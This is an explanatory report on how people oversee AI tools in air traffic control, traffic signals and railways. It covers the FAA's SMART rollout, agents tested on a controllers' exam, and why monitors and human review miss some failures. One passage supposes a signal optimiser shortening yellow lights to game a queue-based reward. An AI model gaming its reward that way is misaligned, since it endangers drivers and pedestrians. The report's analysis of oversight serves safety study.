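Some recommendations go to people outside the FAA. According to CAPA's *FAA Administrator* (2026), FAA administrator Bryan Bedford said in October that the agency would use SMART to recommend changes to airlines' schedules, and denied that it meant to "nationalise" them.

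Planning and control also overlap more than the fact sheet suggests. NBC Palm Springs' *FAA Begins Rolling Out AI Tool to Help Manage Air Traffic* (2026) gives the example of a controller who has one aircraft speed up slightly while another slows down, so that they arrive with better spacing. Because those aircraft are already in the air, such advice would have to reach the controller within minutes, and a review in Washington followed by another in Warrenton could easily take too long. If SMART starts giving this kind of advice, the FAA will need faster oversight than it now describes.

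### What the FAA's figures leave out

The FAA launched SMART around Washington on 21 September 2026. Shepardson reported in *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool* that the agency would first use it to reschedule flights cancelled because of bad weather, and only later to coordinate schedules and routes before departure. On 10 November, the FAA announced that it was extending SMART to all 22 en route centres.

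According to the same announcement, which AVweb reported, 180 flights had taken new routes with SMART's help. On average, each arrived 10 minutes sooner and burned almost 80 gallons less fuel. That works out at between three and four flights a day and a total saving of about 30 hours and 14,000 gallons.

These figures measure efficiency, and they do so incompletely. A saving of 10 minutes is presumably relative to the time the flight would have taken on its original route, which is an estimate. The average also covers only the rerouted flights. If a controller has to slow two other flights to make room for a rerouted one in a busy sector, the figures don't include their delay.

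The figures don't measure safety. Judging it would require the FAA to report how often SMART's advice overloaded a sector, how it affected controllers' workload, and how many recommendations were bad. Even if all 180 reroutes were harmless, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1 in 60 such reroutes do harm, using the method behind the 3 billion hours in "Why should supervision be stricter where failure can kill?" People had also accepted these recommendations, so the results reflect SMART together with its reviewers and are little evidence of how often SMART alone is wrong.

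Knowing how many recommendations the local managers refused would help, but that number is hard to interpret on its own. If managers refuse 2% of recommendations, the tool may be very good, or the managers may be approving nearly everything without much thought. To tell the difference, analysts would need to review a sample of both accepted and refused recommendations and work out which ones were sound.

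### The dispute over testing

More than two dozen lawmakers asked the FAA on 9 October to suspend SMART. They wanted to see its safety evaluations, including how it would perform in severe weather or during equipment outages, according to AVweb's *Lawmakers Seek Pause on FAA AI Tool*. They also asked about the planned 90-day evaluation, what standards SMART had to meet before it could expand, and who would be responsible if a recommendation contributed to an accident.

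FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace* quotes another complaint from the letter, that frontline staff had heard about the launch only days in advance or not at all. The lawmakers attributed this to "several sources", so it's hard to check. At the launch, the US public radio network NPR reported a public statement by the controllers' union, NATCA, that it had not helped design, test or implement SMART and so couldn't say how it would affect controllers. This doesn't show that the FAA failed to train the traffic managers who use the tool. But controllers have to handle the traffic that results from its advice, and they are well placed to notice if that traffic becomes harder to manage.

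A second group, of 23 House Democrats, asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to investigate. MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA’s AI-Based Air Traffic Tools* reports that they questioned why the FAA had started in some of the country's most congested airspace and worried that SMART might "hallucinate" safety-critical information. That word fits generative models, such as chatbots that make up court cases, better than predictive ones. SMART presumably can't make up a runway closure, but it can still make a confident forecast that turns out to be wrong.

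Transportation secretary Sean Duffy replied that SMART was essentially "dumb AI" and that controllers would always control the airspace. His reply addressed the fear that software would direct aircraft, but the lawmakers had mainly asked about testing and training. According to Davis, officials later said that phased operational testing, staff training and assessments had come before the nationwide expansion, and that staff at the SMART centre review recommendations around the clock. Pope and AVweb noted that the 10 November announcement did not answer the lawmakers' questions about testing and training.

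If the 90-day evaluation began with the launch, it was due to run until about 20 December, and the FAA extended SMART to the whole country with 40 days left. The agency can still change or withdraw the tool based on the evaluation, but the remaining findings will come too late to inform the decision to expand.

Twenty-four House Democrats wrote again on 24 November to say that they had received no substantive information showing that the FAA had validated SMART before expanding it. CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool* reports that they asked for the validation data by 30 November, along with details of any backup in case SMART failed. They also cited reports that the FAA may have retaliated against employees who raised safety concerns. The FAA declined to comment publicly and said it would respond to the lawmakers directly. AVweb's *Lawmakers Question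 FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout* reports that the FAA has ruled out SMART as a contributor to the nationwide ground stop of 13 November (see "What happens when the control system itself fails?"), because the tool doesn't feed information directly into the air traffic control system.

The opposition politicians' request for the test results is reasonable, even though they have an interest in making a government project look reckless. The FAA also has a decent case for SMART. Most of SMART's mistakes would cause congestion, people have time to catch them, and refusing a recommendation usually causes little more than a delay. A planning tool therefore needs less evidence of safety than one that separates aircraft, but it still needs some, and 180 shorter flights are not evidence that it is safe.

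### Two programs take the trainees' exam

An AI that chose headings and heights for aircraft would need to meet a much higher standard. Researchers have worked on automating these decisions for more than 50 years. Carvell and colleagues consider EUROCONTROL's ARGOS prototype the closest anyone has come. As of January 2026 it was not in operation, and it relied on heuristics (practical rules for finding a good solution) instead of recent AI methods.

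Carvell and colleagues blame the slow progress partly on unrealistic tests. Academic researchers tend to simplify air traffic control until it suits their preferred technique, so a good score may mean little in a real control room. The Carvell team's work is part of Project Bluebird, a partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, the company that runs most of Britain's air traffic control. The team tested AI agents with the exam that NATS gives its trainee controllers.

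The exam comes from the first course that new NATS trainees take, which lasts five months and follows requirements from Britain's Civil Aviation Authority. Trainees control about 30 simulated exercises in a fictional sector called Medway, speaking by radio to people who play the pilots. Instructors grade them on safety, controlling, planning, coordination with neighbouring sectors, communication and "human factors", which includes their attitude and how they recover from mistakes.

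NATS staff and the researchers spent a year adapting the course for machines. They kept the first four subjects and left out communication and human factors. The agents send instructions straight to the simulator, so they never have to understand a pilot. An agent could get full marks in this exam and still make the mistake from the first section, where the AI's left turn was dangerous because of something a pilot had said on the radio.

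The researchers also checked that their simulator matched the one at the college. They replayed the instructions from 46 trainee runs and compared the resulting flight paths with the original ones. On average, aircraft were within about a quarter of a nautical mile of their original position and about 40 feet of their original height. In each exercise, fewer than 8% of aircraft exceeded the error limits that instructors had suggested, and the team checked those cases by hand.

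Two agents took the exam. *Hawk* follows rules that its developers wrote after interviewing controllers and studying training materials. One set of rules keeps aircraft safely apart, and another shortens their routes and gets them to cruising height sooner. *Falcon* treats the sector as an optimisation problem. It describes each flight as a series of points and heights, which an evolutionary algorithm repeatedly varies, building on the best results. Neither agent learned to control traffic from past data, so the results provide little evidence about how neural networks would perform.

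Each agent controlled three 30-minute exercises that its developers had not seen. An instructor watched each run and wrote a report, grading every subject on a four-point scale from "not achieved" to "fully achieved". A separate assessor then read the reports and decided whether the agent was satisfactory in each subject. A candidate must be satisfactory in every subject to pass. There is no fixed pass mark. One small slip probably won't fail a candidate, but a pattern of errors may.

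The table shows whether the assessor found each agent satisfactory.

| Agent and date of exam | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Hawk, January 2025 | No | No | No | No |
| Hawk, August 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

So neither agent passed. Falcon was satisfactory only in coordination, which mostly means handing each aircraft to the next sector at the agreed height. Its developers had required every solution to do this.

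Hawk improved a lot between the two rounds, and the written reports seem to have helped. In January, the assessor found three cases of aircraft missing their exit heights and noted that Hawk's plans seemed short-term. The developers changed Hawk to detect conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance. In August, every aircraft left at the right height. However, the second round appears to have used the same three exercises, and the developers had already read detailed reports on how Hawk handled them. Some of the improvement may therefore not carry over to new traffic.

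### Do the instructors agree with each other?

An exam that relies on judgment is only useful if different examiners would give similar grades. To test for this agreement, the researchers replayed 19 scenarios of about 30 minutes each, some controlled by human trainees and some by agents. At least seven instructors graded each scenario independently.

The average rank correlation between pairs of instructors was 0.59, where 1 means that they ranked the performances in the same order and 0 means that their rankings were unrelated. Kendall's W, which measures agreement across the whole group from 0 to 1, was 0.64. Agreement was clearly lower when the researchers repeatedly shuffled the grades at random, so chance doesn't explain the result. The instructors were about as consistent when grading agents as when grading humans.

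Carvell and colleagues call this strong agreement, which slightly overstates it. The two statistics also aren't independent evidence, because with seven or eight graders, an average correlation of 0.59 implies a Kendall's W of about 0.64 or 0.65. That correlation is high enough to separate clearly better performances from clearly worse ones, but two instructors could still disagree about a borderline candidate. This is a good reason to have a separate assessor read several reports before deciding.

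### Keeping aircraft apart by luck

Both agents failed on safety, even though the assessor recorded no loss of separation in the comments on either one. A test that only counted violations would have given both a perfect score.

The instructors were applying a stricter standard, which controllers call *ensuring* separation. An instruction should leave the aircraft safe even if the controller can't give another. Suppose one aircraft is climbing from 30,000 to 36,000 feet, and another is crossing its path at 33,000. A controller could clear the first aircraft all the way up, relying on it to climb fast enough to be well above the other before their paths cross. Or she could stop it at 32,000 feet until they have passed, which keeps them safely apart even if the first aircraft climbs slowly, the wind changes or the radio fails.

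For Hawk, the assessor recorded one unsafe instruction and six failures to ensure separation. Falcon failed to ensure separation in multiple scenarios. In all these cases, the aircraft stayed apart because events went roughly as predicted.

Failures like these are hard for a supervisor to catch. When an aircraft climbs through another's height with room to spare, nothing on the radar screen looks wrong, and an overseer who judges the AI by what happens will learn to trust it. To catch these failures, the overseer has to judge each instruction by what could have happened, which takes about as much thought as making the decision herself. The exam tested whether Hawk and Falcon could control traffic, and the instructors who graded them had nothing else to do. It wasn't designed to show whether a busy controller would have stopped those seven instructions.

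A pass would also have meant less for an agent than for a person. Trainees who pass this course still need much more training before they can control real traffic. Examiners can assume that a trainee who does well for 90 minutes has ordinary common sense, such as knowing that a pilot who sounds confused may not follow an instruction, but they can't assume this of an agent. An agent could do well on all three exercises and then fail in a way that no trainee would, so it needs a wider range of tests than a trainee does.

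### Mallard, an agent built to be checked

Mallard, another Project Bluebird agent, is intended to make plans that meet the standard Hawk and Falcon failed. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a rules-based agent that simulates every solution before committing to one.

Mallard works only in *systemised airspace*, where aircraft follow fixed GPS-guided lanes. This greatly reduces the number of options. If a controller can choose any heading in steps of five degrees and any of 20 heights, she has 1,440 combinations for one aircraft and about 2 million for a pair. With three lanes and 20 heights, there are 60 combinations for one aircraft and 3,600 for a pair.

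Every few seconds, Mallard goes through the following steps:

1. It takes a plan for each aircraft, starting from the most efficient route through the sector.
2. It simulates the next hour for all aircraft in the sector and those due within 15 minutes. It repeats this with different winds and slow pilot responses, and also checks what would happen if every aircraft lost radio contact for 15 minutes.
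3. If it finds conflicts, it takes the earliest one and classifies it by the two aircraft's relative headings, speeds and vertical movement.
4. It looks up a ranked list of standard solutions for that type of conflict and tries the first. It changes only the part of each plan that caused the problem.
5. It simulates the whole sector again. If the solution has created a new conflict or left another one, it tries to solve that too. If it can't, it goes back and tries the next solution on the list.
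6. It accepts the first plan that is safe for everyone, and gives each instruction when the aircraft reach a specified position relative to each other, not at a fixed time.

Suppose two aircraft are flying towards each other in the same lane at the same height. Mallard's first option is to move each one 3.5 nautical miles to its own right, which puts them in lanes 7 miles apart. The aircraft are meant to stay within a mile of the centre of their lanes, so they should pass at least 5 miles apart. Kent and colleagues call this a guarantee, but the navigation standard requires that accuracy for only 95% of flight time. The aircraft would pass less than 5 miles apart if they drifted towards each other by more than 2 miles in total, which is unlikely but possible.

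If the new lane brings one aircraft too close to a third, the second simulation should reveal it. Mallard would then undo the change and perhaps have one of the aircraft descend. Once Mallard has moved an aircraft right to avoid a conflict, it is not allowed to move that aircraft left until the conflict has passed. This rule stops it from switching back and forth between two incompatible solutions.

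The loss-of-radio check is close to what the instructors mean by ensuring separation. A plan that is safe only if the controller gives another instruction in five minutes fails the check, so Mallard rejects it. In the climbing aircraft example, simulations under different conditions should also favour stopping at 32,000 feet if there is a realistic chance of a slow climb.

Mallard stops searching after applying three solutions in a row, even if conflicts remain. If each conflict had five possible solutions, Mallard would have to simulate at most 155 altered plans, so the search is fast. But taken literally, this limit means that one search can't fix four conflicts, even if they are unrelated and each is easy to solve. A busy sector could well have four in an hour. Kent and colleagues say they chose the limit during testing and it could be higher, although the worst-case number of simulations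 grows about fivefold with each extra step.

### What can a controller check?

Mallard keeps a record that links every instruction to the conflict it was meant to solve, the solution it chose and the condition that triggered it. An instructor can replay the record and see why an aircraft turned when it did. If the ranking of solutions is poor, an expert can point to the entry that needs changing, which would be almost impossible with a neural network. The record is therefore very useful for systemic oversight, where people look for faults afterwards.

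It's less useful to a controller on duty, who has no time to read it. Kent and colleagues therefore propose a simpler display for live use. It would show the planned paths, warn of conflicts and list instructions ready for her to review and issue. She would see the reasons behind a decision only if she asked for them.

She would then check Mallard's plan against its own predictions, so if the simulator has the wrong wind, the plan and the predictions will both look fine. Kent and colleagues acknowledge that poor data or modelling errors would carry through to the agent's decisions. A clear record of the reasoning shows that Mallard followed its rules, but not that its predictions were right. A separate trajectory predictor with its own data would give the controller a better check on those predictions.

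There is still little evidence that Mallard works. British controllers and instructors who reviewed example scenarios said that its logic broadly matched their own, and suggested some changes to the rankings. In early simulator tests on a small part of the NATS course, Mallard found and solved conflicts without causing new ones. Kent and colleagues do not report failure rates, and Mallard had not yet taken the full exam.

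Mallard also depends on people for the hardest cases. It assumes that pilots follow instructions and that there is no severe weather or equipment failure. If storms forced aircraft out of their lanes, human controllers or other tools would take over. If Mallard finds no safe plan in ordinary conditions, it sends the two aircraft to unoccupied altitudes and alerts a controller, which the researchers count as a failure in tests.

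Mallard is meant to handle routine conflicts so that controllers can concentrate on unusual situations. But a controller who takes over in a storm would need to know where every aircraft was going and what Mallard had planned for it, when many of those plans no longer applied. Kent and colleagues leave open how controllers should override Mallard and how much information they would need.

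## How do people stay in charge of traffic signals?

Traffic signals depend much less on human approval than air traffic control does. For decades, machines have changed the lights without a person approving each change, and people stay in charge mainly by deciding in advance what the machines can do. An AI that takes over the timing of a junction is subject to the same limits.

### What happens at a junction

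Engineers group the movements at a junction into *phases*. At a simple crossroads, one phase might serve north-south traffic and another east-west traffic, with extra phases for turns across the oncoming lane. The Federal Highway Administration, the US road agency, counts the green, the yellow that follows it and the short all-red pause after that as one phase. A full round of phases is a *cycle*.

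The *signal controller* that runs the phases is a computer in a roadside cabinet. Some controllers give each phase a fixed green, usually with different plans for different times of day. Others are *actuated*, meaning they vary the green according to the vehicles that detectors pick up. In both types, a *minimum green* keeps the light from changing back before the first drivers have moved off, and a maximum green keeps a busy road from holding the junction indefinitely. The Federal Highway Administration's *Traffic Signal Timing Manual* lists driver expectations and the time a queue needs to clear among the reasons for a minimum. The sequence also has *barriers*, which ensure that the controller never selects conflicting movements at the same time, according to the glossary of National Academies Press' *Signal Timing Manual, Second Edition*.

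Operators at a traffic management centre oversee the signals by watching cameras and detector data from many junctions. *OGL traffic signal basics* (2023), a guide from MARC, the regional council for the Kansas City area, explains that operators in some places can order a different timing plan after a crash or during roadworks. They choose between plans and leave the individual green lights to the signal controller.

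### Why no optimiser may shorten the yellow

When a light turns yellow, each approaching driver has to stop or carry on. At 50 km/h, a car covers 13.9 metres a second. A driver who takes 1 second to react and then brakes at 3 m/s² travels about 14 metres while reacting and 32 metres while braking, so anyone at least 46 metres from the line can stop. A driver closer than that can't stop comfortably and must be able to reach the line before the red. Covering 46 metres at 13.9 metres a second takes 3.3 seconds. In general, for reaction time t, speed v and deceleration a,

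yellow = t + v/(2a) = 1 + 13.9/(2 × 3) ≈ 3.3 seconds

Suppose an optimiser cut the yellow light to 2.5 seconds. A car covers about 35 metres in that time, so a driver between 35 and 46 metres from the stop line when it came on could neither stop comfortably nor reach the line before the red. A few drivers might be in that stretch each cycle, and some would run the red light through no fault of their own.

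An AI would have a strong incentive to shorten the yellow. The yellow and a two-second all-red pause together take about 5 seconds, so with four phases they fill a quarter of an 80-second cycle. If the AI's reward depends on queues and it trains in a simulator where cars never crash, shorter yellows have only benefits. Making the yellow too long is also a mistake, because the Federal Highway Administration warns that drivers start to treat it as extra green. The AI therefore shouldn't be able to shorten or lengthen the yellow.

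Engineers still have choices to make when they use the formula. Arizona DOT (2019), the state's transport department, assumes a reaction time of 1 second and a deceleration of 10 feet per second squared (about 3 m/s²), but allows decelerations from 8 to 12. At 50 km/h, those limits give yellows of 3.8 and 2.9 seconds. DDOT, the transport department in Washington, DC, uses the same reaction time and deceleration as Arizona but never allows a yellow shorter than 4 seconds. Baltimore Metropolitan Council's *Summary of Guidelines for Determining TS Change Clearance Intervals by ITE* describes a newer formula from the Institute of Transportation Engineers, which also covers drivers who slow down before entering the junction. For a driver who approaches at 50 km/h and turns at 25, it gives about 4.5 seconds. So 3.3 seconds is right for level roads and traffic going straight ahead, and someone who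 knows the junction has to decide whether those conditions apply.

### The conflict monitor

A signal controller can malfunction, whether or not an AI is giving it instructions. US junctions therefore have a separate device, the *conflict monitor*, which checks the signals that reach the lamps. If it detects greens for two conflicting streams of traffic, it overrides the controller and switches the whole junction to flashing lights. The chapter of the US national manual reproduced in Roundabout Tech's *Flashing Operation of Traffic Control Signals* requires a monitor that can start the flashing mode, an independent flasher to run it, and a manual switch so that a person can start it too.

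Wisconsin DOT's *Highway Traffic Signals* requires a driver facing a flashing red to stop, then allows them to go when it would be legal at a stop sign. According to TxDOT's *Flashing Operation*, a malfunction should produce flashing red in every direction, although Texas allows a flashing yellow for the main road during maintenance. Flashing red in every direction is a slow way to run a busy junction, but it doesn't depend on anyone in the control centre noticing the fault. It can last for hours, because the lights keep flashing until a technician repairs the fault, according to Jefferson County's *Is it possible for two conflicting directions of traffic* (2021).

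The monitor cannot detect every dangerous fault. Jefferson County notes that crashes and strong winds occasionally turn a signal head so that the wrong stream of traffic can see its green. The electrical signals are still normal, so only someone looking at the street can tell that anything is wrong. A technician could also enter the same mistaken list of permitted greens in both the signal controller and the monitor, and the monitor would then allow a dangerous combination.

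A person can stand in for the device in one situation, when a worker operates temporary signals by hand on site. Some US highway agencies have decided that the worker's ability to intervene is enough protection in that case, according to the Federal Highway Administration. That might be reasonable at roadworks, where the worker stands next to the one set of lights they have to watch, but it would make no sense for an operator with several hundred junctions.

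Put together, these parts give a design in which an AI can be wrong about traffic without showing conflicting greens:

- The AI requests the next phase or the length of a green.
- The signal controller carries out the request only within its minimum and maximum greens, and always adds the full yellow, the all-red pause and the pedestrians' crossing time.
- The conflict monitor checks the result at the lamps, using neither the AI's data nor its software.

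This is how a junction with the most demanding severity and controllability ratings can use an AI that nobody has shown to be reliable. But the AI must also be unable to edit the limits. If it can upload whole timing plans that include yellow times, only a check on each plan before it takes effect can prevent an unsafe yellow time.

### Three degrees of authority

Within those limits, cities and researchers give AI very different amounts of control.

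| System | What the AI does | Who can intervene, and how fast | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green Light | Recommends small changes to existing plans | A city engineer, with no deadline before the change; afterwards by reversing it | Streets |
| Surtrac and its successors | Set the greens, replanning as often as every second | An operator, by ordering another plan, usually after the effect is visible | Streets, with the best-known figures from nine junctions |
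| Learned controllers | Choose the next green or its length | In simulation, nobody; in one street trial, experts who approve plans and supervise changes during incidents | Mostly simulation |

Google's Green Light suggests changes to signal timing but has no connection to the signals themselves. It works out a junction's current timing from phone movement data, then might propose moving 5 seconds from one phase to another. City engineers approve or reject each suggestion, and can implement an approved one in as little as five minutes with their existing tools, according to Google Research's *Green Light*. The project was running in 18 cities by May 2025, according to Google's *Our project to reduce traffic emissions with AI has expanded* (2025). Vancouver began a pilot in July 2026, according to Daily Hive's *City of Vancouver partners with Google's Green Light AI program*.

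The most useful account comes from Jascha Franklin-Hodge, Boston's former Chief of Streets, in the Eno Center for Transportation's *Giving Boston the Green Light*. Boston has used the recommendations at more than a quarter of its 900 signalled junctions, and delay at the changed junctions fell by 13% on average. Engineers reversed the changes at about a third of the locations because the changes didn't help or made things worse. It's not clear whether the 13% includes those locations. If it doesn't, and the reversed changes had no effect on average, the average reduction across all the changed junctions would be about 9%.

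People had reviewed and approved every change that was later reversed, so their approval was a poor guide to whether a change would shorten delays. Review was probably better at catching mistakes about the junction itself. The dashboard shows the AI's version of how the phases work, which Franklin-Hodge writes is sometimes wrong, especially at complicated junctions. An engineer can check it against the real signal plan, an independent source that the traffic managers who review SMART's routes have no equivalent of. The city says Boston's engineers assessed each recommendation for safety before using it, and they had as long as they needed, which makes this strong oversight in the sense used in the first section.

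Afterwards, Green Light measures the effect and recommends keeping or reversing the change. This shortens the feedback loop to a few weeks, but Google then supplies both the advice and the evidence about whether it worked. The measurements are about drivers, so a change that makes pedestrians wait longer could easily count as a success. Google has also claimed a "potential" for up to 30% fewer stops, but Popular Science noted that the company had not published official numbers.

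### When the AI changes the lights itself

Surtrac, developed by Carnegie Mellon University, removes the approval step. The software at each junction predicts when the cars it has detected will arrive, plans the green lights accordingly, and sends neighbouring junctions a forecast of the traffic to expect from it. It can repeat this every second, so nine junctions can produce up to 540 plans a minute, too many for an operator to approve or veto one by one. The operator can only watch the traffic and order a different plan if something looks wrong, by which time the AI has changed the lights many times.

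US Department of Transportation's *A decentralized signal system pilot showed overall improvements* describes the first test, on twelve routes through nine junctions in Pittsburgh. Average travel time, speed, stops and waiting time all improved by more than 25% overall. A later account from the department puts the reduction in waiting at 40% and in emissions at 20%. Results from real streets are much more valuable than a simulation, but they depend on how good the old timings were, so a city with well-tuned actuated signals should expect smaller gains. Miovision, which sells the commercial successor, still advertises the same 40% and 20%, citing the initial Pittsburgh deployment.

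Evaluators later switched the system on and off along a 23-junction corridor in Pittsburgh. They found significantly fewer stops with it on, while the travel-time gains they reported varied by direction and time of day. None of these figures include crashes or near misses. A system that saves time probably isn't causing chaos, but a 25% shorter journey doesn't show that the system is safe, just as 180 shorter flights didn't show that SMART was.

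### Controllers that learn

Surtrac plans with a method that its designers wrote. In *reinforcement learning*, a program instead tries actions in a simulator and gradually favours those that earn a higher reward, typically for shorter queues. Recent work has made the simulated junctions more realistic. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) uses the same eight-phase structure as real US signal controllers and reports 11 to 32% less delay than well-tuned actuated signals at one junction. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) also keeps to realistic timing limits and beats both fixed and actuated control. It too simulates a single junction, so it can't show how the improved flow affects the next one.

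A bigger problem is traffic that differs from the training data. *Systematic Analyses of Reinforcement Learning Controllers in Signalized Urban Corridors* (2026) identifies unexpected demand and unfamiliar road networks as the main obstacles to using these controllers on streets. *Traffic-R1* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows the size of the effect on a simulated network from the Chinese city of Jinan. Journeys averaged 453 seconds with fixed timings, 663 seconds with a reinforcement learning controller trained on a different network, and 263 seconds when the same method was trained on the Jinan network. An operator who had seen only the 263-second result would have no reason to expect such poor performance after a road closure changed the traffic.

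Zou and colleagues try to solve this with a language model that reads a text description of the queues, writes out its reasoning and picks a phase. Without training on the test networks, it achieved shorter journeys than every other method in that comparison. But journeys were only 1.5 to 7% shorter, depending on the traffic data, than with *MaxPressure*, a simple rule that favours the movement with the greatest build-up of traffic. In three of the five cases, the best of the controllers trained specifically for each network achieved shorter journeys than the language model, although Zou and colleagues write that their model outperforms such controllers.

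Their model is one of the few used on real streets. It works on ten junctions in an unnamed Chinese city and, according to the abstract, manages signals that affect over 55,000 drivers a day. The appendix describes a much less autonomous system, because regulation and safety requirements made direct control by the model "infeasible". For routine traffic, the model drafts the next day's timing plan from a forecast, and experts at the traffic authority approve the plan before anyone uses it. The model can adjust signals immediately only during incidents, under expert supervision.

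The trial alternated weekly between the model and manual control for six weeks, counting only weekday evenings, or about 15 evenings for each method. Average queues fell from 34.5 under manual control to 31.3 under the model, and the longest fell from 50.3 to 48.1. These results are encouraging but weak, because the trial was short and had no reported margin of error or safety measure. Daily staff time fell from over two hours to a little over half an hour. This may well be a saving, as Zou and colleagues present it, but it leaves the experts only a few minutes per junction each day for all their work, including the review that makes the arrangement safe.

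### Can an operator use the AI's explanation?

Reinforcement learning controllers give little insight into their decisions, as *OracleTSC* notes. Language models can explain theirs, but the explanation can be wrong even when the decision is right. Training that rewards only the final choice of phase also reinforces any faulty steps that led to it, according to *ProcessLight* (2026), which proposes checking each step against the traffic data. An operator who reads the reasoning to decide whether to trust the model could then be reassured by a faulty argument that happened to reach the right decision.

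The other problem is that people can't read the model's explanations quickly enough to supervise each signal change. The model that Zou and colleagues deployed writes an average of 437 tokens, or perhaps 300 words, in under 2 seconds. A person needs more than a minute to read that much, while each green light in the team's simulations lasts 15 seconds. Explanations of this kind suit engineers who approve signal plans in advance or investigate queues afterward.

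Another option is to add a second AI as a checker. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Dual Large Language Models Architecture with Herald Guided Prompts*, acknowledge that language models used for signal control are prone to hallucinations, and have one model correct the output of another. Their system cut average travel time by 20% in simulations covering 224 junctions. The improvement in traffic flow is plausible, but two language models working from the same forecast may well miss the same error, so the second cannot replace a conflict monitor. The review *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025) describes a fine-tuned model that detected and resolved traffic conflicts with 83% accuracy on simulated junction data. The review treats this as a strong performance, but an error in about one case in six is far too many for a safety function.

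### The dangers that no monitor detects

A badly timed junction can hurt people even if it never shows conflicting greens. The European Commission mentions gridlock and blocked ambulances in its traffic light example. Whether a person in the control centre can do anything about such harms depends on how quickly they develop and whether they appear on her screens.

Ambulances usually have help from *preemption*, in which an approaching emergency vehicle triggers a special sequence that gives it a green. The hard limits still apply, except that the US rules in Roundabout Tech's *Steady Stop and Go Operation of Traffic Control Signals* allow a yellow, which normally has to lead to red, to return to green when preemption begins. An AI can do better by preparing several junctions at once. In simulations by Zou and colleagues, emergency vehicles waited an average of 8 seconds with their model and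 22 seconds with MaxPressure. But the model receives incident information as text, so it can't make room for an ambulance that nobody has reported. In a separate test on written reports of crashes, school traffic and similar incidents, it chose an appropriate phase 85% of the time.

A green light also doesn't help an ambulance stuck behind cars that have nowhere to go. An operator can help here. A dispatcher can phone her, and a camera can show her the blocked street. She has perhaps a minute or two to hold a light green further along so that the queue can clear. She needs the authority to do this without first persuading the AI's supplier that something is wrong.

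Pedestrians are much easier to overlook. Franklin-Hodge's example is a longer cycle near a train station, which might help cars but would make people on foot wait. Suppose pedestrians arrive at random and can start crossing during 7 seconds of each cycle. Lengthening the cycle from 80 to 120 seconds raises their average wait from 33 seconds to 53, and their maximum wait from 73 seconds to 113. Some will give up and cross on red. The control centre would get no alarm, because the lights are working and the car queues are shorter.

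Pedestrians therefore need to be protected before the plan takes effect. Boston guarantees at least 20 seconds for a 45-foot crossing, however much traffic there is. Someone who steps off the kerb 7 seconds after the signal changes can then cross safely at about one metre a second. The Chinese city requires a pedestrian phase in the morning and evening peaks. An AI optimiser has to work around limits like these, just as it does with the yellow. But they don't settle how long is too long to wait, which Franklin-Hodge rightly treats as a question of values that a smarter AI couldn't solve.

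Queues are the most visible danger, but only if someone is watching the right place. He reports that improving one junction can push the queue to another with less room. A motorway exit with 300 metres of space holds about 43 cars in one lane. If 15 cars arrive each minute and 12 get through on green, the queue reaches the motorway in about 14 minutes, and drivers at full speed meet stationary cars. An operator who notices the queue has plenty of time to lengthen the green. A queue growing at the same rate between a junction and a level crossing 50 metres away reaches the tracks in just over 2 minutes, and the warning of an approaching train may be much shorter.

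With hundreds of junctions to watch, she probably won't notice either queue unaided. A detector at the top of the exit ramp could alert her while half the space is still free. At the level crossing, the response has to be automatic. The approaching train triggers signal preemption, which overrides the AI's plan and gives the cars on the tracks a green light so they can move off.

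## How do people stay in charge of railways and power grids?

Railways divide control much as signalled junctions do. A strict, fairly simple device rules out dangerous combinations, and people choose among the safe ones, lately with advice from AI. Power grids also have protective devices, but none rules out every dangerous state, so grid operators must prepare for failures before they happen.

### Interlocking and dispatching

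On a railway, *dispatching* means deciding which train goes first, while the *interlocking* is the system that prevents unsafe routes from being set. When a signaller requests a route from platform 2 to the main line, the interlocking checks that the track is empty and that no conflicting route is in force. It then moves the points (the movable rails at a fork), locks them and clears the signal. The points stay locked until the train has passed. If another train already has a route across the same track, the interlocking rejects the request, whether the signaller or a computer chose the route.

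This logic is simple enough to work without electricity. Until the end of 2025, trains heading east from Munich depended partly on an 1899 installation, according to Bloomberg's *Century-Old Signals Hold Back Advance of AI Trains in Germany*. Its staff pulled levers and turned cranks connected by wires to the points and signals. Nearly a fifth of the interlockings of Deutsche Bahn, Germany's state-owned railway, are still mechanical.

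Railways have kept AI out of interlockings because it has little to offer there. Engineers can determine exactly whether two routes conflict, list the answer for every pair of routes at a station, and check the whole list. They couldn't check a neural network this way, and interlockings usually have to meet the highest integrity level. Germany's modernisation plans also leave decisions about whether routes are safe to conventional software, which would run in data centres, while AI might later coordinate the traffic, for example by slowing a train because the track ahead is occupied, according to iDNES.cz's *Moderní vlaky, historické tratě. Německou železnici brzdí sto let stará zařízení*.

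Dispatching has no such list of answers. Ten trains that need the same track could use it in about 3.6 million different orders, each with different effects further down the line. More than 40,000 trains run in Germany every day, and according to Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *Artificial Intelligence in the Capacity and Traffic Management System*, largely manual planning and dispatching quickly reach their limits. A bad dispatching decision also normally causes delays of minutes rather than deaths, because the interlocking still blocks unsafe routes.

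This protection works only while nobody bypasses it. Signallers need a way to move trains when equipment fails, so they can authorise a driver to pass a red signal. In 2016, a signaller at Bad Aibling in Bavaria, distracted by a game on his phone, wrongly gave this authorisation. Two trains collided head-on and 12 people died. Advice from an AI would be much more dangerous while the protection is bypassed, because a mistake about which train should go first could lead directly to a collision.

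### An assistant for German dispatchers

DB InfraGO, the Deutsche Bahn subsidiary that runs the tracks, has been testing an assistant called ADA-PMB since 2020. Zieger and Richta (2025), in *DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB*, explain how it works:

1. It takes a snapshot of the timetable, track closures and train positions.
2. It lists the possible routes and speed profiles for each train.
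3. An optimisation program spends up to 60 seconds looking for the combination of routes, speeds and train orders with the least delay at passenger stops, taking account of train priorities.
4. It compares the result with what has happened since the snapshot and produces recommendations, such as letting an express overtake a freight train at the next station.

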